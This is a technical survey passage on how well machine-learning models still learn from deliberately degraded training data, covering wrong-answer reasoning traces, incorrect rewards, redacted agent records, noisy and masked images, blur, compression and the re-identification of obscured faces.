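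*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, found almost no difference between training on solutions with right answers and training on solutions with wrong ones. Yu, Liang and colleagues had a model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 solutions with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They then trained several models on each set. Training on the wrong-answer solutions produced 94.7% of the improvement that training on the right-answer solutions did.

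Yu and colleagues also tested the models on the training problems, where memorised errors should do the most harm. A 4-billion-parameter model solved about 13% of them before fine-tuning, 36.4% after training on right answers, and 34.6% after training on wrong ones. It hadn't simply memorised the wrong answers, perhaps because it went through the data only three times.

### Models without earlier training

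These language models had all been pretrained on a lot of mathematics. Yu and colleagues got similar gains when they fine-tuned models only on problems the models could already solve, which suggests that the worked examples mainly taught a way of working through problems. A model that doesn't yet have the skill could depend much more on the content of the examples.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed at most 15 calculation steps. Every training example ended in the correct answer, but the researchers damaged the written solution before it. They scrambled the words and numbers in the opening sentences in some versions, and swapped in the solution to an unrelated problem in another.

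| Solution shown in training | Accuracy, up to 15 steps | Exactly 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None, only the answer | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so the 20-step results in the last two rows show almost no skill. Well-formed solutions to the wrong problem led to slightly lower scores than no solutions. This counts against the idea that structure alone teaches reasoning, and fits the view that damaged examples work best when they draw out something the model has already learned.

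However, light scrambling did no harm, even on problems longer than any in training. The scrambled sentences still contained the right names and numbers, and the rest of the solution was intact. Text that looks badly damaged to a person may still contain most of the information a model needs to learn from it.

Models trained only on answers still solved most of the easy problems, so a developer who corrupted or deleted the worked solutions would have limited only the harder part of the skill.

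### Correct and incorrect rewards

Reinforcement learning can repair the damage from bad examples. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. They inserted realistic errors into the solutions, such as multiplying where the problem calls for division, and carried each error through the later steps. Given two attempts per problem, the model solved 43.6% of problems after training on correct solutions and an average of 13.8% when all the solutions were corrupted. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards then raised both figures to about 60%.

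Deleting the solutions would have offered little protection either. After eight three-line examples with nonsense sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and the same reinforcement learning, the model scored 69.3%. With reinforcement learning alone, it scored only 35%, but the scoring required an exact format, which the eight examples taught. The correct answers used for the rewards were side information, and they were enough to rebuild the skill. Misra and colleagues tested one small model on one set of problems, so results may differ for larger models and harder subjects.

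Rewards can also be wrong. If the scoring program gives the wrong reward at random with probability *q*, the advantage of right answers is multiplied by 1 − 2*q*, the same factor as for flipped labels, so training still favors right answers as long as *q* is below one half.

Rewards that consistently favour wrong answers have no such advantage to preserve. Yet Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Shao and colleagues that models' reasoning improved even with incorrect rewards. Averaging can't explain this. More likely, reinforcement learning drew out abilities from pretraining, much as flawed worked examples seem to. If so, incorrect rewards are a weak way to suppress a skill that a model already has, but the result doesn't show that a model could learn a new skill from them.

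### Redacted records of an agent's work

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, leave detailed records of what they did. A company may want to publish these records so that others can check the work, without giving away its methods. In *REDACT*, Xu, He and Fung (2026) built a system in which one language model lists the formulas, thresholds, tool choices and checks that the company wants to protect, and another replaces them with general descriptions. The system removed 70.6% of the listed items and kept at least 91% of the evidence needed to check the work.

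The researchers then measured how much the records helped other agents with the same 75 tasks. The agents either worked from a guide that a model had written from the records, or retrieved similar records and read them in the prompt. None of these tests involved training a model on the records. The researchers did fine-tune small models on them, but only to see whether hidden markers in the text would reveal the copying.

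| Help available to the agents | Average success rate across six models |
|---|---|
| None | 45.2% |
| The company's private guides | 58.1% |
| Original records | 50.1% to 53.9%, depending on the method |
| Redacted records | 43.4% to 46.1% |

Redaction lowered success by 6.7 to 8.0 points, which removed nearly all the benefit of having the records. In a separate test of retrieval with one model, Claude Opus 4.6, the drop was smaller, at 4.2 to 5.3 points. With eight redacted records in the prompt, that model succeeded 52.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% with no records and 57.5% with eight original ones. The redacted records may still have revealed some of the method, but with five runs of each task, the 2.7-point gain over having no records could easily be chance.

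Redaction did better here than random damage did in the label experiments because it aimed to remove the same formula or threshold from every record of a task, so reading more records didn't necessarily help. It needed the list of protected items to do this well. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the records without the list, guides distilled from the rewritten records kept about half of the private guides' benefit, measured by the share of intermediate checks passed. Training on thousands of redacted records could still recover more than retrieving a few, particularly if different items slip through in different records.

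### Why scattered errors cancel

Random errors differ from one another, so across thousands of worked examples of a skill such as multiplication, the right answer is still the most common one and a model can learn it. The chess models benefited in the same way because their training games came from players who made different mistakes.

A specific fact has much less of this protection. If an incubation temperature appears in only three documents, and a program replaces it with a different random number in each, there is no majority value for the model to learn. If all three contain the same false number, the model will probably learn that number. Training on deliberately false biology texts is based on this idea. The same approach could in principle work against a skill, but the developer would have to repeat a consistent error across thousands of examples and keep correct examples from outnumbering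 them.

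## Training image generators on noisy and masked pictures

Random noise in pictures cancels out across a dataset much as random labels do. A network can learn to remove noise, and even to generate clean pictures, without training on a clean one. But generators trained only on noisy pictures have so far been clearly worse than those trained on clean ones. Adding a few clean pictures closes most of the gap, unless the noise is very heavy.

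### Removing noise without clean pictures

A denoiser is a network that removes noise from pictures. Developers normally train it by giving it a noisy picture and penalising the squared difference between its output and the clean original. In *Noise2Noise*, Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) replaced the clean original with a second noisy copy of the same picture. The network cannot predict the random noise in the second copy, because the first contains no information about it. The output with the lowest expected penalty is therefore the average of all the targets that could go with the first copy. If the noise is zero on average, it cancels out of this average, so the network learns to give the same output as it would with clean targets.

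Lehtinen and colleagues compare this to estimating a room's temperature from unreliable readings. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the readings. Larger errors don't change the value the mean approaches as readings accumulate, as long as the errors still average zero.

In tests on photographs with noise of standard deviation 25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the denoiser scored 31.61 decibels after training on noisy targets and 31.63 after training on clean ones. A higher score means a closer match to the original. Both scores correspond to a typical error of about 7 brightness levels per pixel, down from 25 before restoration.

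In that test, the program generated fresh noise throughout training. *Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* (2025) reports that noisy targets slightly reduce quality when the dataset is finite. But noisy pictures are also easier to collect. Lehtinen and colleagues compared two ways of using 2,000 noisy exposures, assuming that the average of 19 exposures is a clean picture. Training on two noisy exposures of each of 1,000 scenes worked better than training on one noisy exposure and one clean average of each of 100 scenes, so the number of scenes mattered more for learning a general skill than having a clean picture of each.

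Other kinds of damage need a different penalty. Lehtinen and colleagues removed random text printed over photographs by replacing the squared penalty, which favours the mean, with an absolute penalty, which favours the median. This works as long as fewer than half of the pixels are wrong. A penalty that favours the most common value still worked when they replaced 90% of the pixels with random colours, because the true colour remained more common than any other. Clipping is harder to deal with because noise can't make a white pixel brighter, so it darkens white pixels on average and the errors no longer cancel.

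Releasing only one noisy copy of each picture gives little protection. *Noisier2Noise* (2019) describes a method that adds more noise to that copy and trains a network to remove the added noise. The restored pictures were within 0.5 decibels of those from Noise2Noise.

None of these methods recovers detail that the noise has destroyed. Where several originals are plausible, the network outputs their average, which looks smooth.

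### From denoisers to generators

A diffusion model generates pictures by repeatedly removing noise. During training, a program adds a known amount of noise to each picture, from almost none to so much that the picture disappears, and the network learns to predict the original. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise, gets the network's prediction, moves a small step towards it, and repeats. The first predictions are blurry averages of many possible pictures. As the noise falls, fewer pictures remain possible and the predictions become sharper.

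If a network can learn to remove noise by training only on noisy pictures, it may also be able to learn to generate clean pictures from the same data. The first demonstration, *AmbientGAN* (Bora, Price and Dimakis, 2018), used an older kind of image generator called a generative adversarial network. In this design, one network, the generator, produces pictures, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bora, Price and Dimakis had only damaged pictures to train on, so they damaged the generator's output in the same way before passing it to the discriminator. The generator therefore had to produce pictures that would resemble the training pictures after being damaged.

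A generator trained only on damaged pictures can learn to produce clean ones if only one distribution of clean pictures could have produced the damaged ones. Bora and colleagues proved that this condition holds for random masking at any rate below 100%. Their proof gives no practical guarantee, because the number of pictures it requires grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Still, their generator produced faces after training on portraits with 95% of the pixels hidden.

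Another experiment reduced each handwritten digit to two one-dimensional projections, taken at random angles. When the data included the angles, the generator learned what the digits looked like. Without the angles, it learned their shapes but not which way up they go or whether they are mirrored. More projections could not have supplied this information, because rotated or mirrored digits would have produced the same data.

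### Ambient Diffusion

Diffusion models need a different trick. The obvious approach to masked pictures is to train as usual and leave the missing pixels out of the penalty. But then the network pays nothing for whatever it puts in the gaps. In Ambient Diffusion, Daras and colleagues solved this by hiding some of the pixels that they did have:

1. The dataset contains pictures with, for example, a random 90% of the pixels missing.
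2. The training program hides another tenth of the remaining pixels and adds noise to the rest.
3. The network receives the result, along with a map of all the gaps, and predicts the whole picture.
4. The program grades the prediction on every pixel that was present in step 1, including those it hid in step 2.

Out of every 100 pixels, 90 were missing from the start, the program hides about 1 more, and 9 stay visible. The network has to fill all 91 gaps, but the program can grade only the one it hid. Neither the picture nor the map shows which gap that is, so the network can lower its penalty only by filling every gap as well as possible. Daras and colleagues compare this to a test where the teacher grades only some of the questions and the students don't know which.

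They proved that this teaches the network to make the best possible prediction for every pixel if the masks vary enough. For every combination of gaps the network receives, each missing part must have some chance of being one the program can grade. Random masks meet this condition, but a black bar over the eyes in every portrait doesn't.

Researchers usually score image generators by Fréchet inception distance (FID). They run real and generated pictures through an image-recognition network and compare the average and spread of the features it computes. A lower score is better, and zero means that the average and spread match exactly. Scores for different datasets aren't directly comparable.

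| Pixels hidden | Celebrity faces (CelebA-HQ) | Animal faces (AFHQ) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.26 | 2.41 | 1.85 |
| 20% | 4.18 | 4.47 | 11.70 |
| 60% | 6.08 | 10.11 | 28.88 |
| 80% | 11.19 | 16.78 | 46.27 |
| 90% | 25.53 | 41.00 | Not reported |

Hiding 60% of the pixels in the celebrity faces roughly doubled the FID, and hiding 90% multiplied it by eight. The FID rose much more for the small photographs, and Daras and colleagues think their low resolution may be the reason.

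Some of this loss comes from how the program generates pictures, not from missing information. The network learned to complete masked pictures, so the program keeps applying a mask during generation. It fills the gaps with the network's averages, which makes the result blurrier. Daras and colleagues proved that an exact method exists in principle but found no practical version, so these scores aren't an upper limit on what a generator could learn from masked pictures.

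### Learning faces without copying them

Diffusion models often memorise small datasets. When Daras and colleagues fine-tuned DeepFloyd IF, a large open-source image generator, on 3,000 celebrity portraits, it often generated near-identical copies of them. They then repeated the fine-tuning on portraits with 80% of the pixels deleted. The new model still produced convincing faces, though of somewhat lower quality, and the researchers found no near-copies.

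To measure this, they generated 10,000 pictures from each model and used another network to score how closely each picture resembled its nearest training portrait. A score above 0.95 roughly means the same person, and one below 0.75 usually means an unrelated face. The model trained on masked portraits scored clearly lower. In models trained on the full face dataset, hiding a larger share of the pixels also reduced copying, but it lowered picture quality too.

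This is good evidence that masking can reduce memorisation of records while preserving a general skill. But the model didn't learn what faces look like from the 3,000 masked portraits alone, because DeepFloyd IF had already trained on a large collection of clean pictures. The models trained from scratch are better evidence that a model can learn this from masked pictures alone, and they used ten times as many faces.

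The masked portraits may also still identify people. When Daras and colleagues used a model trained on masked faces to fill in portraits with 80% of the pixels missing, its typical error was about 12 brightness levels out of 255 (a score of 26.8 decibels). Anyone who obtained the masked files could probably restore many of the faces well enough to recognise them. The researchers say they can't make a strict privacy claim without assumptions about the data.

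### Training only on noisy pictures

Unlike masking, which leaves the surviving pixels exact, noise changes every pixel. In *How Much Is a Noisy Image Worth?*, Daras and colleagues trained more than 80 diffusion models to measure how much models can learn from noisy pictures. They used CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ and ImageNet, which range from 30,000 to about 1.3 million pictures. The strongest noise in most experiments had a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white). This is about as strong as the noise in the Noise2Noise test, so the pictures looked grainy but were easy to recognise.

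A diffusion model trained on noisy pictures can learn to remove any amount of noise greater than the pictures already contain. Suppose a picture has noise with a variance of 1, and the training program adds more noise with a variance of 1. The program still has the less noisy version, so it can train the network to undo the addition. On average, the network's correction removes half of the total noise, so doubling the correction gives the best estimate of the clean picture.

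This doesn't work below the noise level of the data, because the program has no cleaner version to use as a target. Daras and colleagues compared three ways to handle the last steps of generation. On ImageNet with the strongest noise, using the network below that level anyway gave an FID of 18.08, while stopping there and taking the network's prediction as the finished picture gave 6.03.

Their third method, consistency training, gave the best score, 5.32. If the program continues many times from the same half-finished picture, the later predictions will differ from one another, but when the network predicts correctly, their average should equal the current prediction. Training the network to satisfy this rule extends what it learned at high noise to lower noise. The method also made training two to three times slower and used twice as many processors.

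Even so, all these scores are much worse than the 1.41 that the same kind of model reached when trained on clean pictures. The gap was smaller with weaker noise, where the scores were 2.26 for a standard deviation of 0.05 and 2.99 for 0.1. It was also smaller on ImageNet than on the two smaller datasets, as one would expect if more data can partly make up for noise.

*Learning Clean Generative Processes from Noisy Measurements* (Kruse, Baldassari and Dokmanić, 2026) extended consistency training to other kinds of noise, such as the grain in pictures taken in very low light. On CIFAR-10, with an average of 16 photons for a white pixel, consistency training lowered the FID from 109 to 8.19. With 613 photons, consistency training reached an FID of 3.98.

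These scores look better than those of Daras and colleagues, but the experiment gave the network far more information than a fixed set of noisy pictures would. Kruse and colleagues never trained the network on clean pictures, but they drew two new noisy copies of every picture in each of 2,000 passes through the data. Together, the 4,000 copies of each picture contained nearly everything in the clean original. A white pixel received about 64,000 photons in total across the copies, enough to work out its brightness to within about one level in 255.

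Their microscopy experiment used fixed measurements, but these also included many views of the same thing, with 512 very dim frames of each of four areas of plant tissue. Consistency training improved the FID from 55.7 to 44.7. As with masks, a developer should therefore add the noise only once and give duplicates the same noise.

Using the wrong model of the noise made the generated images worse. On the same photon data, two diffusion models that relied on Gaussian noise had FIDs 11.0 to 17.5 higher than the model with the correct noise at the two brighter settings, and more than six times as high at the dimmest. An unusual kind of noise might therefore hinder someone who doesn't know how the developer produced it.

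### Adding a few clean pictures

Noisy pictures became much more useful when Daras and colleagues mixed in some clean ones. They trained on the clean pictures at every noise level, and on the noisy ones only at levels above the noise already in them. This took no more compute than ordinary training because it didn't require consistency training.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | ImageNet |
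|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 1.99 | 2.40 | 1.41 |
| All noisy, with consistency training | 11.93 | 12.97 | 5.32 |
| 10% clean, the rest deleted | 17.30 | 11.92 | 10.57 |
| 10% clean, the rest noisy | 2.81 | 2.75 | 1.68 |

Noise limited these models much less than deletion did. Deleting 90% of ImageNet raised the FID from 1.41 to 10.57, while adding noise to the same 90% raised it only to 1.68. Even adding noise to all the ImageNet pictures limited the model less than deleting 90% of them, though on CelebA-HQ the two had about the same effect.

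An even smaller clean share can help. With 1% of CIFAR-10 clean (about 600 pictures), the FID was 3.53, compared with 11.93 when every picture was noisy. With 10% clean and noise twice as strong, the FID was 3.56. On ImageNet, longer training and other adjustments lowered the FID of the 10% clean mixture from 1.68 to 1.55.

Daras and colleagues also estimated from these experiments how many noisy pictures are worth one clean picture. On ImageNet, training on 30% clean and 70% noisy pictures scored 1.59, slightly better than the 1.65 from training on 70% of the dataset, all clean. The noisy pictures therefore helped at least as much as another 40% of clean ones would have, so at most 1.75 noisy pictures are needed to replace a clean one. The same reasoning applied to another pair of scores gives a minimum of 1.5, although those two scores differ by only 0.01.

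The researchers give the same range for all three datasets, but their CIFAR-10 scores imply that it takes more noisy pictures than that to replace a clean one. Training on half of the clean pictures alone scored 2.40, which is better than the 2.81 from training on 10% clean and 90% noisy pictures. The noisy 90% therefore helped less than another 40% of clean pictures would have, so replacing one clean picture would take at least 2.25 noisy ones.

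These values apply only if at least 10% of the pictures are clean. A model trained on all of ImageNet with noise added to every picture scored worse than one trained on a clean 30% of it (4.34), so each noisy picture was worth less than a third of a clean one.

The cluster theory behind the experiments also suggests that noisy pictures can help find the clusters' rough layout, while clean ones are used to find their exact positions. Finding the rough layout takes roughly as many good samples as there are numbers in a picture, or about 12,000 for a colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels. If the samples had twice the noise, about 200,000 would be enough, ignoring constants. The number of good samples needed for the exact positions doesn't depend on the size of the picture, so it can be much smaller.

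Daras and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no method could get much more out of the noisy samples. But they caution that clusters may not capture the full complexity of real pictures.

### Why a few clean pictures are enough

Noise hides fine texture before it hides broad shapes. It adds the same amount of variation at every scale, while most of the variation in natural pictures is in broad shapes. A noisy photograph of a dog still shows where the dog is and how it is standing after the individual hairs have disappeared.

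Diffusion models also work from coarse to fine. At high noise, the network determines the picture's layout, and at low noise it adds texture. It can learn layout from noisy pictures, so it needs clean ones only for texture.

Learning texture doesn't require many pictures. In *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a picture a denoiser needs to see around each point. When there was little noise, a small neighbourhood worked almost as well as the whole picture. Every clean picture contains many such neighbourhoods, and the 600 clean pictures in the CIFAR-10 experiment contain 375,000 overlapping patches of 8 × 8 pixels.

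FID may also make the recovery look more complete than it is. Daras and colleagues point out in the study of noisy pictures that FID penalises errors in structure more than errors in fine texture, so a generator that gets texture slightly wrong could still score well. This matters little for generating convincing faces, but it could matter a lot for a medical scan in which texture indicates disease.

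### Borrowing detail from other pictures

Ambient Diffusion Omni extends the same idea to damage that nobody can describe exactly, such as the mixture of poor lighting and motion blur in ordinary photographs. Daras and colleagues add more and more noise to clean and damaged pictures until another network can barely tell the two kinds apart. They train the generator on both kinds at that noise level and above, and on only the clean pictures below it.

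In one test on CIFAR-10, researchers blurred 90% of the pictures. At the strongest blur, training on everything as if it were clean gave an FID (a measure of image quality where lower is better) of 45.32. Deleting the blurred pictures gave 8.79, and using them only at high noise levels gave 6.16. Keeping damaged pictures can therefore give worse results than deleting them if developers don't allow for the damage, and somewhat better results if they do.

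The method works best when the damage is to fine detail. Masks, fog and colour shifts also affect broad shapes, so the pictures need much more noise before they look like clean ones, and that much noise leaves little to learn from. A developer who wants to limit learning would therefore get more protection against this method from these kinds of damage. But Ambient Diffusion can still learn from randomly masked pictures, because it uses information about which pixels are missing.

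Clean pictures of a different subject can help too. Daras and colleagues trained a generator on a tenth of a collection of dog pictures and got an FID of 12.08. Adding cat pictures, mainly at low noise levels where only small patches matter, improved it to 8.92, because small patches of cat fur look enough like dog fur to be useful. Even adding abstract computer-generated patterns instead helped a little, lowering the score to 10.98. Removing every clean picture of a subject therefore doesn't remove every source of its fine detail.

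Low-quality pictures also helped at a larger scale. Daras and colleagues trained a text-to-image generator on four datasets, including one of 10.7 million pictures made by an outdated generator. Using that dataset only at high noise levels improved the FID on a standard test from 12.37 to 10.61. Fine-tuning the generator on only the best pictures instead gave a slightly better score, 10.27, but the pictures it produced were less varied.

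### Heavier noise

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 doesn't hide what is in a picture. Protecting privacy or copyright usually takes much more noise, which makes learning harder. Lu, Wu and Yu (2025) argue in *Stochastic Forward–Backward Deconvolution* that training a good generator on Gaussian-noised pictures alone is nearly impossible because of the slow rates of deconvolution. They propose starting with a small set of pictures free of copyright problems.

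Lu and colleagues' method first trains a diffusion model on the clean pictures. The model then denoises the noisy ones, trains on the results, and denoises the original noisy pictures again, more accurately. After several rounds on CIFAR-10, the FID was 6.31 with 4% of the pictures clean and 3.58 with 10%. They also found that the first step can use clean pictures from a similar dataset.

*Noise-Robust Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) describes related methods that use only damaged pictures, alternating between restoring them and retraining the model. Their success depends on where they start, because they can settle on a poor solution. Clean pictures provide a better starting point.

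A follow-up by Lu, Lo and Yu, *SFBD Flow*, updates the denoised pictures gradually instead of replacing them all in each round. It shows how the strength of the noise changes the number of clean pictures needed:

| Dataset | Noise (standard deviation) | Clean pictures | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 50 | 3.12 |
| CelebA | 0.2 | 50 | 3.19 |
| CelebA | 1.38 | 1,500 | 5.40 |
| CelebA | 1.38 | 50 | 20.21 |

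At the lower noise level, a generator given 50 clean pictures did better than an older one trained entirely on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, which scored 4.04, though a stronger one scored 1.97. At the higher level, where the noise's standard deviation is more than two thirds of the range from black to white, 50 clean faces were far too few, but 1,500 restored most of the quality.

Heavy noise can therefore limit what a generator learns, but only while clean pictures are scarce. Adding heavy noise is useful to a company that wants to protect particular photographs, because the company can supply the missing detail from pictures it has permission to use. It is much less useful for keeping a generator from learning a common subject such as faces, because anyone can find 1,500 clean portraits. Noise would be a more serious obstacle if only the developer had photographed the subject and no similar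 pictures could supply the detail.

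## Blur, compression and protective alterations of images

Blur, downsampling and compression, unlike noise and random masks, remove the same kind of fine detail from every picture, so a model can't recover it from more pictures with the same damage. But many skills don't depend on fine detail, and for those that do, a few clean pictures from elsewhere can supply a convincing substitute for what was removed.

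### What downsampling, blur and JPEG discard

Downsampling usually replaces each block of pixels with their average, so shrinking a picture from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 pixels turns every 49 pixels into one. Two neighbouring pixels with brightness 100 and 120 have the same average as two with 90 and 130, so the small picture can't show which pair was in the original. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) expresses this with algebra. If A is the measurement (here, downsampling) and X is the scene, some patterns v have Av = 0, so A(X + v) = AX, which means that adding v to the scene leaves the small picture unchanged. In the example, v subtracts 10 from one pixel and adds 10 to its neighbour.

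Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which weakens fine patterns much more than coarse ones. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of two pixels keeps 73% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 16 pixels, 29% if they repeat every 8, and 0.7% if they repeat every 4. Someone who knows the strength of the blur could in principle restore the weakened stripes by amplifying them, but image files normally store brightness in whole levels from 0 to 255. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels and originally varied by 12 levels above and below the average would vary by less than a tenth of a level after the blur, and rounding would usually erase them.

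JPEG compression separates brightness from colour, splits the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from flat to very fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result. With a divisor of 50, for example, a pattern of strength 20 becomes zero. The divisors are generally larger for finer patterns because these contribute less to what people see (*Shield*, 2018). The table normally depends on the quality setting rather than the picture, so all pictures saved at the same setting lose their weak fine patterns in the same way.

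However, degrading every picture by the same amount may not remove the same details from every object. A small photograph of a dog ten metres away won't show individual hairs, but a close-up shrunk to the same size might. A model trained on pictures taken from many distances can therefore learn details that most of them don't show. To hide a feature reliably, a developer would have to match the blur to the feature's size in each picture.

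### What recognition models still learn

In *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) shrank every ImageNet picture to three small sizes, then trained and tested networks at each size. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

| Picture size (pixels) | Parameters in the best network | First guess right | Right class among the top five guesses |
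|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 8.9 million | 40.1% | 64.9% |
| 32 × 32 | 37.1 million | 59.0% | 81.1% |
| 64 × 64 | 37.6 million | 67.7% | 87.4% |

At 32 × 32, the best network almost matched AlexNet, a 2012 network that used pictures with about 50 times as many pixels. This comparison understates the effect of shrinking the pictures, because networks improved a lot between 2012 and 2017. Newer networks trained on full-size pictures get about 75% to 78% of first guesses right, so shrinking the pictures to 32 × 32 probably lowered accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points.

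Larger networks learned much more from the same small images. At 32 × 32 pixels, accuracy rose from 20% for a network with 0.13 million parameters to 59% for one with 37.1 million. A developer who tests a degraded dataset only on a small network could therefore badly underestimate what a larger one would learn from it.

The loss of accuracy also varied between classes. At 32 × 32 pixels, one network's top five predictions included the correct label for every trolleybus but for only 26% of plastic bags. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also compared six ways of shrinking the images. The five that blend neighbouring pixels gave similar results, while the one that copies a single original pixel for each new pixel did worse.

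Blurring only the faces in a picture reduces accuracy far less than shrinking the whole picture. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) used a face detector and paid workers to find the faces in 1.4 million pictures, 17% of which contained at least one. They trained 15 networks on the original pictures, on copies with blurred faces, and on copies with grey boxes over the faces. On average, the networks' first guess was right 70.0% of the time with the originals, 69.4% with blurred faces and 69.1% with grey boxes.

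Accuracy fell most for objects that people hold or wear near their faces. Blurring reduced top-five accuracy by 8.9 percentage points for harmonicas and 8.7 for masks. But Yang and colleagues blurred the test pictures too, so these drops may be due as much to the objects being obscured during testing as to the networks learning less about them.

The blurring did little to stop networks from learning about faces later. Yang and colleagues took eight networks trained on the blurred pictures and fine-tuned them on 5,000 clear celebrity portraits to recognise attributes such as smiling. They scored 53.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 53.1 for the same networks first trained on the original pictures and 45.1 without any earlier training. The researchers suggest that the first stage taught only general visual features and that fine-tuning taught the networks about faces. If so, blurring faces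 in a general collection won't hinder anyone who has a few thousand clear ones for fine-tuning.

A model can learn from damaged pictures without having them restored first. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, including blurred, noisy and compressed ones. In these models, a visual network turns each picture into a numerical description, and a connector network passes the description to a language model. The researchers trained another network to restore the descriptions of damaged pictures before they reached the connector. When the connector had trained only on clean pictures, restoration lowered the score in 30 of 36 combinations of model and test. When it had also trained on damaged pictures, restoring their descriptions first gave a better score in only 10 of the 36.

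Most of the differences were small, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether each was statistically significant. Still, the results fit the data processing inequality, which implies that restoring a damaged picture adds only what the restorer learned elsewhere. A model can also learn to use the damaged picture directly.

### Restored detail and invented detail

Developers train a restoration model on pairs of clean and damaged pictures, from which it learns what missing detail usually looks like. It may draw sharp eyelashes on a heavily blurred face, but it bases them on other people's faces, because the blurred picture contains almost no information about that person's eyelashes.

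In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that a restoration generally can't be both as accurate as possible and completely natural-looking. Suppose a pixel was either black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and the damaged picture doesn't show which. Mid-grey (0.5) has the lowest average squared error, 0.25, but it looks wrong because the original pixel was never grey. Choosing black or white at random looks right, but half the choices are wrong by 1, so the average squared error is 0.5. They also proved that a completely natural-looking restoration never needs more than twice the lowest possible squared error.

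They also compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs to four times their width and height. None had both the lowest error and the most natural-looking results. Among the best programs, those with more natural-looking results were less accurate.

Always choosing the most likely original doesn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, Blau and Michaeli added noise to images of 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blank squares. As the noise increased, this rule restored more of the digits as blanks. Because the blanks were all identical and each digit was drawn a little differently, a blank was far more likely than any particular drawing of a digit.

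In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off between realism and certainty. By their strict definition, a perfectly realistic restoration varies exactly as much as the originals that could have produced the damaged picture. They prove that the uncertainty in such a restoration's errors is at least twice the uncertainty that remains about the original after seeing the damaged picture.

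Their simplest example is a single number with Gaussian noise added. If the number and the noise both have a variance of 1, the most accurate estimate has an average squared error of 0.5. A perfectly realistic estimate has an error of 1, the same as ignoring the measurement and always guessing the average.

A realistic restoration can therefore be useless as evidence about a particular picture, and it may not be the best one for recognition either. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) proved in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that no restoration method can in general minimise distortion (such as squared error), unnaturalness and classification errors at once.

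Invented detail matters most in medicine. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of software that restores quickly acquired brain scans. The restored images matched or exceeded the quality of standard scans in 95.7% of sequences, but the software introduced new artefacts in 84.8%. Some artefacts looked like possible disease, and doctors needed other scans of the same patients to rule it out. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) shows a false structure that a restoration model added when it enlarged a CT image whose resolution had been reduced fourfold.

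Comparing a restored picture with the damaged one catches only some invented details. *HalluGen* (2025) distinguishes invented details that conflict with the damaged picture from those that fit it. A false spot will pass the check if blurring the restored picture again makes it disappear. Detecting that error requires the original picture or knowledge of the subject.

Iagaru and colleagues prove a limit on the size of such errors when a restoration looks realistic and agrees with the measurement. No invented detail can be larger than the biggest difference between two realistic pictures that could have produced the same measurement. They also prove that methods whose answers vary too little must invent some small details. A developer could use the same idea to test a blur by looking for very different faces that become indistinguishable after blurring, since the blur hides very little if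 there are none.

### Recognising an obscured face

Invented detail makes it hard to reconstruct a stranger's face, but someone can still match a blurred face to a person on a list of candidates. Choosing one person from 530 requires only about 9 bits of information. A portrait of 224 × 224 pixels, pixelated in blocks of 16 × 16, still has 196 blocks, each with its own shade of grey. These are far too few to show fine detail, but they can easily contain the 9 bits needed to identify the person.

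In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) obscured portraits of known people, trained networks to name the people in them, and then tested the networks on other obscured portraits of the same people.

| How the faces were obscured | People on the list | Correct by guessing | Correct with clear faces | Correct with obscured faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
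| YouTube's face blur | 40 | 2.5% | 95.0% | 57.8% |
| Blocks of 16 × 16 pixels | 40 | 2.5% | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| Blocks of 16 × 16 pixels | 530 | 0.19% | 75.5% | 57.6% |

The slightly higher score for pixelated faces in the second row comes from one extra correct answer out of 80. The researchers themselves couldn't recognise the faces that YouTube had blurred, so a network may still be able to identify someone in a picture that looks anonymous to people. With 530 candidates, the right person was among the network's top five guesses 72% of the time.

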